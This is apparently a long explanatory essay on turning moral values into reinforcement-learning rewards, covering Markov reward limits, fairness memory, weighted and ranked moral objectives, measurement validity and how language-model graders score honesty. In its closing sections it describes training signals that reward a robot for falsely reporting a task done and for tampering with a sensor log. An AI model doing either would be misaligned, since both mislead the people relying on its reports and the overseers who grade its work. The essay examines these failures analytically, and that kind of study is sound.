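Abel and colleagues also designed algorithms that find a Markov reward for a task or report that there is none. For each policy, the algorithm calculates how often the robot will take each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality. The algorithm solves these inequalities with linear programming, a standard method. For a set of acceptable policies, it only needs to compare them with unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Given Maria's and Omar's requests, it would find the two incompatible inequalities and report that no Markov reward exists.

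They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no reward function that expressed them. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. We can't infer from random tasks how often moral tasks fail, but equal treatment is a bad case because its two acceptable policies differ in every state.

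The algorithm also needs a complete description of the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who does not know which building the robot will work in may therefore be unable to choose its reward.

### A fair lottery

Now suppose the pharmacy has one packet left and Maria and Omar have equal claims to it. Many people think the robot should toss a coin. If giving the packet to Maria earns a reward of a and giving it to Omar earns b, tossing a coin earns (a + b)/2 on average, which cannot be more than the larger of a and b. Tossing a coin can be among the best policies only if a = b, and then always giving the packet to Maria is just as good.

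Skalse and Abate prove in general that, under a Markov reward, a policy that mixes several actions can never be the only optimal one. Each state has a set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from those sets. Their example is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. For Omar, the result means that a robot could give Maria the last packet every time and still act optimally.

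The designer can avoid this by making the toss a separate action and recording the winner in the state. A reward of 1 for giving the packet to the winner, and 0 for giving it to anyone without a toss, makes the lottery strictly best. This works because "Maria got the packet" and "Maria won the packet in a fair toss" are now different outcomes. If the robot chooses at random internally and leaves no record, the reward cannot depend on whether the choice was random.

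### Several values, risk and what is merely possible

Skalse and Abate examined three further kinds of task. In the first, the designer has several rewards, perhaps one for each person's welfare, and wants to rank policies by some combination of them. They proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking is equivalent to one made by adding up the rewards with fixed weights.

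The theorem excludes many moral views. Suppose three routines would bring Maria and Omar expected benefits of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). A designer who cares most about whoever does worst would choose the third, but no choice of positive weights ranks it first. With equal weights it scores 8 while the others score 10, and with unequal weights one of the others does even better. The theorem also excludes rankings that count how many people reach some minimum, and those that give one reward strict priority over another.

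The second kind of task involves risk. One delivery plan is certain to get medicine to five neighbours, while another has an even chance of reaching eleven or none. The second reaches 5.5 on average, but a cautious designer might prefer the first. Economists usually model caution by making each extra unit count for less, for example by using the square root of the number of deliveries as the score. The first plan then scores about 2.24, and the second scores about 1.66 on average.

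A Markov reward cannot do this in general, because the value of a delivery depends on how many came before it. The first adds 1 to the score, and the second adds only 0.41. Skalse and Abate proved that, at the discount rates designers normally use, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories the same way, they can differ only in scale and starting point, so they also rank all gambles the same way. Raising the penalty for abandoning a stranger from 10 to 20, which made Ana's robot stop for the uncertain figure on the ground, therefore also changed a comparison that involves no risk. Abandoning one stranger became worse than breaking two promises, which carry a penalty of 7 each.

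The third kind of task concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be able to return to its starting point. Ana might want the robot always to be able to reach her within ten minutes. A designer who knows the building could list the places from which this is possible and penalise the robot for going anywhere else, but the list would be wrong if the lift broke down. Skalse and Abate show that such a task has a Markov reward in any one known environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. They sketch, but did not test, a way to learn these tasks in which the agent separately estimates how well it could get back from each state and uses the estimate in its main reward.

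### Adding the past to the state

The designer can remove the contradiction about Maria and Omar simply by replacing the state "Omar is asking" with two states, "Omar is asking and Maria got help" and "Omar is asking and Maria got none". The robot earns 1 for helping Omar in the first state, 1 for refusing him in the second, and nothing for any other decision. Both fair histories now total 1 and both unfair ones total 0. The reward is Markov because the current state now includes the relevant part of the past, whether Maria got help.

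*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method for making a reward depend on past events. The designer adds a memory with a starting value and a rule that updates it after each step from its old value, the action and the new state. Rewarding a kept promise also requires such a memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests, no Markov reward can express this condition.

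One common form of memory is a reward machine, a small diagram of memory values with a reward for each change. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again, so that standard algorithms can use it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an office robot earns 1, 2 and 10 for three tasks, but only if it does them in the right order. A machine for the promise to Ana could look like this:

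| Memory | What happens | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no promise | the robot promises medicine by six | promise open | 0 |
| promise open | Ana gets her medicine by six | no promise | 0 |
| promise open | Ana releases the robot | no promise | 0 |
| promise open | six o'clock passes | amends owed | −7 |
| amends owed | the robot explains and apologises | no promise | 2 |

Breaking a promise and apologising costs 5 in all, so the robot gains nothing by breaking promises in order to apologise. (It also loses nothing by never promising, so it needs a separate reward for being useful.)

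What a reward can express now depends on what the ontology can represent. The machine works only if the robot can tell when it has made a promise, when Ana has released it, and what counts as an apology. Equal treatment is harder still, because the memory also has to record whatever makes two requests morally alike. If Omar's medicine is urgent and Maria's is not, for example, helping only Omar is fair. This brings back the dispute about whether morally relevant features follow a pattern. The memory has to record enough for the robot to distinguish an emergency from a routine errand, but not so much that it could find a difference between any two neighbours.

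Engineers do not always have to write the memory by hand. Gaon and Brafman combined standard learning algorithms with others that infer a memory from the rewards the agent receives, and proved that some combinations eventually find an optimal policy. But the rewards must then depend on the promise, so the person or system that supplies them has to keep track of it.

### What remembering costs

Adding memory multiplies the number of states. Suppose the robot handles 20 kinds of request and must be consistent within each kind. Its state must record whether it has helped, refused or not yet decided for each kind, which gives 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Recording complete histories would usually require even more states, which is one reason Abel and colleagues concentrated on Markov rewards.

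Some kinds of fairness need unlimited memory. Alamdari and colleagues proved that finite memory is enough exactly when the measure of how each person is doing has finitely many possible values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute it. Finite memory is enough for "Treat Omar as you treated Maria", but not for measuring whether the two have received equally many favours over an unlimited future, because the difference between their totals can grow without limit. In practice the robot will run for a limited time, so a large enough counter would do.

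The designer also has to decide when to assess fairness. In another of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccines over four months. Under one plan, country A gets all of its supply in the first two months. Under the other, both countries get 10,000 a month. Both plans end with the same totals, but the first leaves people in country B unprotected for longer.

To speed up learning, Alamdari and colleagues let the agent learn from imagined pasts. If the robot helps Maria and then Omar, the program also calculates the reward it would have earned for helping Omar after refusing Maria. In simulations of a doughnut shop and a bank, agents trained this way treated people more fairly than agents that learned only from real events.

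An agent that remembers everything can still fail to learn fairness when its history is long. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) trained agents to share resources among ten people, two of whom always stood to benefit more than the rest. Agents that tracked everyone's total benefit did well in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than agents with no memory. Agents whose memory of past benefits gradually faded continued to learn, because their totals stayed within fixed bounds.

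Fading memory can also be fairer than perfect memory. If Bob joins a scheme after Alice has been alone in it for ten rounds, an agent that remembers every round equally may give Bob nearly everything until he catches up, even though Alice took nothing from him. But fading memory works better for dividing resources than for keeping promises. If the robot's record of its noon promise lost half its weight every hour, only 1/64 of that weight would be left at six, when Ana is waiting for her medicine.

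### Where more memory does not help

Some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function because they concern situations that never arise. In another example from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so every reward function gives them the same total. Bowling and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. That assumption also rules out preferring the honest customer to the gangster when the two behave alike.

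Reward functions also require completeness, meaning that any two options must be ranked or tied. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can always be compared. A judge may think that neither the just sentence nor the merciful one is better, but also that they are not equally good. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice, yet the judge may remain as torn as before. A reward has to rank the two sentences or declare a tie, however much information the state includes.

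Limits on probabilities conflict with independence. Suppose Ana tells the robot to do as many favours as it can, provided that the chance of her missing a dose is no more than 10%. Doing one favour carries no risk and doing two carries a 20% risk, so under her rule the robot should do one. Now suppose there is an even chance that she will need no medicine tonight, in which case the robot will stay at home. Planning to do two favours if she needs it then carries only a 10% risk, so the robot should plan to do two. Bowling and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in goals that maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above some level.

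Recording more of the evening would not help, because a history shows whether Ana missed her dose but not how likely she was to miss it. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals that depend on such likelihoods do not always fit their definition of a goal. Ana could reasonably reply that her rule makes sense and that the robot needs more than a single total to maximise.

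## Moral constraints, ranked objectives and separate moral rewards

There are three common ways to give a machine moral aims alongside its task. The first is to put a limit on an otherwise unrestricted objective, as Ana's 10% rule does. The second is to rank the objectives, so that the robot compares its options by their moral scores and uses the task scores only to break ties. The third is to multiply the moral score by a weight and add it to the task score. The weight sets how many task points one moral point is worth.

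Suppose the robot has three options when it finds the stranger, with scores invented for the purpose:

| Option | Task score | Moral score | Total at weight 3.5 | Total at weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the stranger | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Call for help in passing | 9 | 0.5 | 10.75 | 11.5 |
| Stop to help | 7 | 1 | 10.5 | 12 |

If morality ranks first, the robot stops, even if stopping would lower its task score to −7,000. If the robot instead has to reach a minimum moral score, it stops when the minimum is 1. When the minimum is 0.5, it calls for help and hurries on, because scoring above the minimum brings no extra reward.

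The weighted sum is harder to predict. Compared with ignoring the stranger, stopping loses 3 task points and gains 1 morality point, so it scores higher at any morality weight above 3. A designer who considered only those two options might choose a weight of 3.5, but the robot would then call for help instead of stopping. Stopping loses 2 more task points than calling for help and gains only 0.5 more morality points, so it scores higher only at weights above 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. The robot therefore ignores the stranger at weights below 2, calls for help between 2 and 4, and stops above 4.

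### Limits on averages and limits on acts

A limit can apply to the robot's average moral score or to each action. Suppose the score must average at least 0.75 over many such evenings. The best policy is then to stop for half of the strangers and, for the other half, call for help without stopping. This gives an average task score of 8, compared with 7 for always stopping. The limit works as a quota, so some strangers get only a phone call even though they need help just as much as the others.

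A limit on each act is closer to what Nozick meant by a side constraint. Engineers can enforce one with a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks the forbidden ones. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, found that an agent trained without a shield can get stuck when one is added. In one simulation, a delivery agent could cross a river by either of two bridges, but a person stood permanently on the bridge on the shorter route. An agent trained without the shield learned to take that route. When Dargasz switched the shield on, the agent kept trying to cross there and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. An agent trained with the shield on used the other bridge and delivered every time without pushing anyone into the water.

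Shields suit prohibitions better than duties to act. A shield could stop Ana's robot from knocking someone over, but the robot would need another mechanism to make it go and help.

### How large the moral weight must be

Designers who prefer a weighted sum can calculate the weight instead of guessing it. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) begins by turning a moral value into a reward. The value consists of norms, which prohibit, permit or oblige acts, and a score from −1 to 1 for how praiseworthy each act is. The agent receives −1 for breaking a norm, the act's score for a praiseworthy act, and 0 for an act that is blameworthy but permitted. A policy counts as ethical only if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as possible.

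Their method then has three steps:

1. Find every policy that is best at some positive weight.
2. From these, pick the policy with the highest moral score and the runner-up.
3. Calculate the weight at which the two tie. Any higher weight is enough.

For Ana's robot, the second step compares stopping with calling for help, which tie at a weight of 4. The first step matters because some options are not the best at any weight. Calling for help would be one of them if it left a task score of 8 instead of 9. Ignoring the stranger would then be the runner-up to stopping, and any weight above 3 would make the robot stop.

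Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path to work. The agent can throw the rubbish aside, perhaps hitting someone, or lose time by taking it to a bin.

| Policy | Task score | Moral score | Best at weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Obey the ban on hitting people | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
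| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Here, too, the second policy, a half-measure, scores highest at intermediate weights. The first and last policies tie at a weight of about 5.5, so a designer who compared only those two might choose a weight of 6 and get the second policy. With a weight of 7.1, an agent using a simple standard algorithm learned to take the rubbish to the bin.

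Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight exists in any finite environment where an ethical policy is possible. That condition excludes many cases. If one norm obliges Ana's robot to keep its promises and another obliges it to help injured people, it can't obey both this evening, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The researchers set such dilemmas aside, reasoning that when there are good arguments for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. But the norms in Ana's case conflict even though most people agree about what the robot should do. The designer could restore the guarantee by adding an exception to the norm about promises, but then the robot would break no norm by being late, and nothing in its reward would favour an apology.

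The definition of an ethical policy is also very demanding. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues include praise to make room for supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty, but then require the agent to earn as much praise as it can, which makes those acts compulsory. Such an agent could end up like the well-digging robots in Baum's story. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept that the definition may seem too restrictive but defend it as necessary for a guarantee.

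The weight depends heavily on the situation, so it is not a reliable measure of how much morality matters. Dargasz applied the method to a delivery agent that sometimes has to rescue people from a river. A weight of 0.53 was enough when the agent always began from the same position. When every possible situation counted, the agent needed a weight of 3.56, because in one of them it was about to complete its delivery and had to turn back. The drowning person's life is worth the same in both cases, but the agent has to give up more to save it in the second.

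### Several values in order

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend the method to several ranked values. They treat the agent's own task as a value called achievement, which might not rank first. They prove that in any finite environment, the values can be weighted so that the best policy under the weighted sum is also the best under the ranking.

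The new theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that a single Markov reward can't in general reproduce a strict priority. They wanted the reward to rank every policy correctly, whereas the theorem concerns only the best one. Suppose a half-trained robot stops for the stranger and then gets lost, scoring 2 on the task and 1 on morality. At weight 5 its total is 7, which is less than the 10 for ignoring the stranger, although the strict priority ranks stopping higher. The guarantee therefore applies to agents that have finished learning.

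Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid pedestrians and bumpy ground on its way to a destination. They ranked safety first, then comfort, then achievement. A car optimized only for achievement scored 10 on that value but −20 and −7.5 on the two others. With the calculated weights, the car scored 6 for achievement and lost nothing on the other two. Achievement had a weight of 1 even though it ranked last, while comfort and safety had weights of only 0.75 and 0.55, because the penalties for bumps and accidents were already large enough without higher weights.

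People still have to rank the values. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues report in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that reordering the three values changes what counts as ethical behaviour for the car. The proof shows that the car learns to follow the order it is given, whether or not that order is good.

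The calculation also takes much longer as the number of values grows. In one series of artificial environments from the 2023 paper, it took about 6 seconds with four values, 49 seconds with five, 12 minutes with six and nearly five hours with seven. Finding the policies that are best under some set of weights takes almost all of this time, so a designer who later changes the ranking can reuse most of the work. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) offers an approximate version for several agents that learn at once.

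### What a moral reward can stand for

These designs treat moral scores as if it were clear what the numbers mean. Knoks and Slavkovik go through the parts of a reinforcement learning system and ask which of their four classes of moral vocabulary apply to each:

| Part of the system | What it can be, morally | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| An action in a state | good or bad | its own reward, or its place in the best policy |
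| An action in a state | required or fitting | its place in the best policy |
| A policy | good, right or fitting | its total reward |
| A reward | an amount of goodness, or a reason for or against | its size and sign |

An action can be bad when judged by its own reward but good as part of the best policy. For example, the robot loses a point by recharging, but this lets it reach Ana later. Knoks and Slavkovik add that this vocabulary is moral only if the system has a separate moral reward. If the reward represents the agent's own interests, the best policy is merely prudent.

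Under their mapping, an action is required whenever it belongs to the best policy, which leaves little room for acts that are permitted but not the best. The same problem made praiseworthy acts compulsory in the game about rubbish.

Knoks and Slavkovik object that a single moral reward allows only one kind of moral reason. Smoking a cigarette is good in that it is pleasant and bad in that it is unhealthy, but one number can represent only the balance. Suppose Ana's robot receives a moral reward of 1 for stopping. This could be 8 for a serious need minus 7 for a broken promise, or 1 for a trivial need with no promise at stake. The robot owes somebody an apology only in the first case, but the reward is the same in both.

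A second objection concerns rewards that mix moral aims with others. In 2019 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues tried to teach ethical values to an agent that plays Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze and can sometimes eat ghosts too. The ethical rule was not to eat ghosts, although the game pays 200 points for each one. As Knoks and Slavkovik describe it, the system had three parts:

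- The first part worked backwards from demonstrations of the desired behaviour to the rewards that would explain it, and then trained a policy on those rewards. The reward it inferred for eating a ghost was about −0.97.
- The second part trained another policy on the ordinary points of the game.
- The third part chose at each moment which policy should play. By adjusting one setting, the researchers could make the agent spare the ghosts or collect more points.

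The demonstrators were trying to win as well as obey the ban on eating ghosts, so the rewards inferred from their play covered both aims. Switching between the two policies therefore does not cleanly separate morality from the task. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that neither policy is the moral one, since no reward in the system represents morality alone. If the policy learned from the demonstrations misses a dot, nobody can tell from its reward whether it was avoiding a ghost or playing badly.

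They prefer ranked values because separate rewards can represent different moral reasons, but they object that a fixed ranking makes one kind of reason more important than another in every situation. If helping strangers ranks above keeping promises, Ana's robot stops for someone with a sprained ankle even on the evening when she needs her medicine to stay alive. If promises rank higher, it leaves the fallen stranger in the street to deliver a routine dose on time. A weighted sum can produce the right choice in both cases by giving a life-saving dose a larger score than a routine one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method loses this advantage because it chooses the weights to imitate a ranking. Designers could instead split the values more finely, for example by ranking promises on which a life depends above everything else, but each extra value makes the calculation much slower.

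Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that achievement belongs among the moral values. If achievement is ranked last, the agent picks the most efficient of the moral policies, which seems right. But the agent will sometimes put its task before a moral value if achievement is ranked any higher.

### Agents that keep their reasons

An agent could instead store its reasons as explicit rules. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* and the thesis by Dargasz both try to combine such reasoning with rewards, but in opposite ways.

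Dargasz gives the agent rules that link a fact to a duty. If someone is in the water, the agent must rescue them. If someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off. A priority order settles conflicts between rules. The agent learns both the rules and their order from a moral judge, which was a program in the experiments. This kind of judge comes from *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024). When the agent does something impermissible, the judge names the duty it neglected and the fact that created that duty. Otherwise, the judge gives no feedback. If a judge told Ana's robot that it should have apologised because it broke a promise, the robot would learn a rule that applied to all later broken promises, and nobody would have to adjust its reward.

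Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by the weight method, over 1,000 runs each:

| | Reason-based agent | Weighted-sum agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone needed rescuing | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The judge had taught the first agent to put rescues before the ban on pushing, and it pushed people in exactly the 44 runs in which the two duties conflicted. The weighted-sum agent discovered that it could wait a moment for the person on the bridge to move and still arrive in time. It also learned where somebody was going to fall in and went there to wait, while the reason-based agent often finished its delivery first. This foresight was possible because the simulation was entirely predictable, which a street is not. (Dargasz trained the second agent with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the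 calculated 3.56, so the guarantee did not strictly cover it.)

The reason-based agent did worse when the outcomes became uncertain. Dargasz placed it in the conflict 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed 456 people off the bridge and made 761 rescues. When that chance rose to 30%, the agent still rushed across the bridge, pushing 450 people off but making only 413 rescues. Dargasz argues that the agent's priority was still reasonable because the judge did not know the odds, but concedes that people may resent the results. Explicit rules make a bad priority easy to find and correct, but this agent's priority took no account of the odds, so the objection to fixed rankings applies here too.

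The agent also still depends on rewards, because it learns by reinforcement how to carry out each duty. As a result, it could have the right reasons by the judge's standards and still do something the judge did not want. The judge expected it to stay off the bridge while anyone was there, but it had learned from its reward only to avoid pushing people. The judge also wanted it to rescue whoever had fallen in first. It was rewarded only when nobody was left in the water, so it began with the nearest person, who was sometimes someone it had just pushed in.

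Both agents put morality strictly before the task, which can be excessive. In another simulation, the person in the water needed help but was in no danger of drowning. The agents could have delivered the parcel on the way by taking a slightly longer route, but both took the shortest route to the person. When Dargasz placed the weighted-sum agent next to its delivery point, the agent walked around the point, probably because delivering the parcel would have ended the run before the rescue.

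### Where the scores come from

Designers usually set moral rewards by hand and adjust them until the agent behaves well. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical drone should lose 10 points for a minute's delay and not 50. They cite research on self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranged from 10 to 1,000. They propose taking the numbers from mathematical models that experts already use. A drone flying over a game reserve, for example, would lose points according to how much an ecological model predicts it will disturb the balance of predators and prey. Across 90 experiments on disaster relief, wildlife and emergency medicine, they found the modelled rewards more consistent and effective than hand-set ones.

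A model can predict harm, but somebody has to decide how much each harm matters. To estimate the need for disaster relief, Rigley and colleagues multiply the predicted deaths, the number of people affected and the cost of the damage, so doubling the cost raises the estimate as much as doubling the deaths. This weighting is a questionable moral judgement that did not come from the experts' model.

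Judged cases are another possible source. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes AJAR, a system that assigns a judging program to each moral value. Each judge considers arguments for and against what the agent did, discards those that other arguments defeat, and turns the rest into a number. The system combines these numbers with the task reward. If Ana had released the robot from its promise, a judge for promises could discard the argument that the robot was late. This handles the kind of defeater Dancy described, but the robot receives only the combined number, whereas Dargasz's judge passes the agent the reason itself, which the agent can use again.

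*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests starting from cases because people can often agree on a verdict when they can't agree on a principle or what it means. It describes researchers who asked experts which dimensions of a case matter, then used a language model to vary initial cases along those dimensions. For Ana's robot, they might vary how badly she needs the medicine, how badly hurt the stranger is, and whether anyone else is nearby. The verdicts would show at what point people switch from favoring one act to favoring the other, which a fixed ranking cannot express.

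Verdicts like these can narrow a weight to a range without determining its exact value. If the judges say that the robot should stop for the stranger rather than just call for help, the weight must be above 4. Suppose they also say that it should walk past someone who has dropped a glove, when stopping would again lose 3 task points and gain only 0.1 morality points. The weight must then be below 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30. If a third verdict required a weight below 4, no weight would fit all three, and the designer would have to look for a morally relevant difference that the scores had left out.

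## From values to measurable targets and training signals

Verdicts on cases can help a designer decide how much weight to give a moral score, but someone also has to decide what earns the score. A robot that gains a point for keeping its promise to Ana needs something it can detect, such as a signal from a sensor on her door. The choice of signal determines what the robot will learn to treat as a kept promise, even if the engineer who installs the sensor doesn't think of that choice as a matter of ethics.

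### From a value to a number

Engineers have a method for turning values into designs. The philosopher of technology van de Poel (2013), in *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, arranged the steps in a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms for responding to those values in the middle, and product requirements at the bottom. One of his examples, according to Delft Design for Values (2018), is housing for chickens. The value of animal welfare leads to a norm that hens should have enough room, which leads to a minimum floor area per hen.

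In slides published by the Dutch professional association KNVI, van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which makes it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context. Specification requires knowledge of that context, such as knowledge of hens if the decisions affect them, but a philosopher can do much of the conceptualisation without it.

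Norms do not follow logically from values, nor do requirements from norms. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* uses autonomy as an example. One norm is that the system should not steer users' decisions, and one requirement is that it show users every option with its pros and cons. A system could meet this requirement and still steer people by putting a favoured option at the top of the list.

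A system that learns from a score also needs a measured quantity. For Ana's robot, the whole chain might look like this:

| Level | Content | What drops out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Be faithful to people who rely on you | |
| Norm | Keep promises, unless released or needed for something much more urgent | Taking care over what one promises, and making amends |
| Requirement | Deliver each item by the promised time | Releases, emergencies and the person with a claim to the delivery |
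| Measured quantity | Share of deliveries that the door sensor logs before the deadline | Whether the bag holds the right medicine, and whether Ana gets it |

In this example, most of the moral content is lost between the norm and the requirement, when a promise to Ana becomes a deadline. But anyone who reads the requirement can see that it makes no exception for emergencies, and can object. The hierarchy is attractive mainly because it puts value judgements where people can argue about them. The last step, choosing a sensor or a database column, tends to get less scrutiny because it looks like a technical decision. A bad choice may become visible only when someone compares the numbers with what happened to people.

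### Whether a measure tracks its name

Psychologists have long had this problem, since they can't observe anxiety directly to check a questionnaire against it. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity, which is whether a measure tracks what it is supposed to measure. A questionnaire can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, without being a valid measure of anxiety, because it may consistently measure something else, such as fatigue.

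No single test establishes construct validity, so researchers check whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, is unaffected by unrelated factors, and predicts the outcomes it should. Suppose an engineer calls the share of on-time deliveries a "promise-keeping score" and uses it to compare two robots. Each robot makes 100 promises. In five cases the robot meets someone in urgent need, and in three others the recipient cancels the promise.

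| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered on time, with no reason not to | 90 | 89 |
| Delivered on time after ignoring an emergency | 0 | 5 |
| Delivered on time after a cancellation | 0 | 3 |
| Late because it helped in an emergency | 5 | 0 |
| Stayed at home after a cancellation | 3 | 0 |
| Forgot | 2 | 3 |
| "Promise-keeping score" | 90% | 97% |

Robot B scores higher even though it forgets more often, pesters people who no longer want a delivery, and leaves injured strangers in the street. The measure fails because factors unrelated to keeping promises well affect the score.

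Training can also spoil a measure that used to be valid. The door sensor's log may match the real deliveries almost perfectly until engineers reward robots for a good log, because tampering with the log can then earn the reward too. This is a version of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. It therefore isn't enough to check a measure against data from before anyone optimised for it.

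### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of measuring the wrong thing comes from American health care. Many hospitals give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places in these programmes are limited, so hospitals and insurers have used commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm.

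The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. It did not use race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients whose scores were in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration, and the hospital passed the names of others above the 55th percentile to their doctors. The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare the scores with the patients' health.

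Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic consideration, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have revealed the problem. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggested several reasons, including less trust in doctors and poorer access to care, which keeps costs low even when patients are very ill.

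The effect on who got help was large. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold. Their share rose to 46.5% in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new predictors on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the predictor forecast total costs, and 26.7% when it forecast the number of active chronic conditions. This comparison is the most useful part of the study for a designer because it isolates the effect of the choice of target.

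The researchers told the manufacturer, which reproduced the result in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. The two groups then worked together on a target that combined health with costs, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, demanding that the company show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

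The value of helping the sickest people survived intact, as did the norm and arguably the requirement. The failure came at the last step, when someone chose to measure dollars instead of illness. Costs were a tempting choice because they were already in the claims data and do rise with illness. The replacement, a count of chronic conditions, is also imperfect because it depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor have fewer of them.

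### How language models receive values

Companies that build language models go through the same steps, but with vaguer values and many more situations. They typically start with a document that describes how the model should behave. They then collect the model's responses to many prompts, have graders score the responses, and train the model to produce responses that score well.

The graders were originally people, who usually compared two responses and picked the better one. Because people are slow, engineers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores that the reward model gives to two responses, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is:

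P(first preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Suppose people prefer a smooth excuse to a blunt confession three times out of four. The reward model is fitted to their choices without any information about their reasons. It fits best when it scores the excuse about 1.1 points higher, since 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 0.75. Reinforcement learning then makes excuses more common.

Language models now do much of the grading. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles. A model then chose the less harmful of two answers by those principles, and its choices trained the reward model. Developers can also train a model to recall and reason about the written principles directly. But whenever training uses scores, a principle affects the model only as far as the grader can apply it.

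### "Be honest", from principle to score

Almost everyone accepts honesty as a value, which makes it a good test, but it still needs a norm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes "be honest" as a good value but not a complete way to make decisions. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the version that the essay discusses, the instruction not to lie can conflict with the instruction to be warm. OpenAI resolves this by asking the model to be polite without telling white lies that could amount to flattery against the user's interests. Users can also override the default of truthfulness, but only explicitly. For example, if Ana asks the robot to play a lying pirate, it may lie in character.

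The next step is to make the norm concrete enough to grade. OpenAI pairs some principles with a short prompt, a good response and a bad one, usually for a case near the boundary. A grader could use such examples to judge a new response. Suppose Ana asks the robot whether it rang the pharmacy about her next prescription, and a grader scores its answer out of ten. The scores are invented:

| What the robot did | What it tells Ana | Score from the conversation | Score with the phone log |
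|---|---|---|---|
| Rang, but nobody answered | Nobody answered | 8 | 8 |
| Forgot to ring | Nobody answered | 8 | 0 |
| Forgot to ring | It forgot, and is sorry | 5 | 8 |

A grader who sees only the conversation can't distinguish the true report from the lie, because the words are identical. Both score higher than the confession, so the training signal encourages a robot that has forgotten to ring to lie, even though the written principle prohibits it. Showing the grader the phone log would expose this lie, but the log doesn't record what the robot believed, and a lie is roughly a statement that the speaker believes to be false. If the robot dialled a wrong number and sincerely thought it had reached the pharmacy, a grader with the log might mark an honest mistake as a lie.

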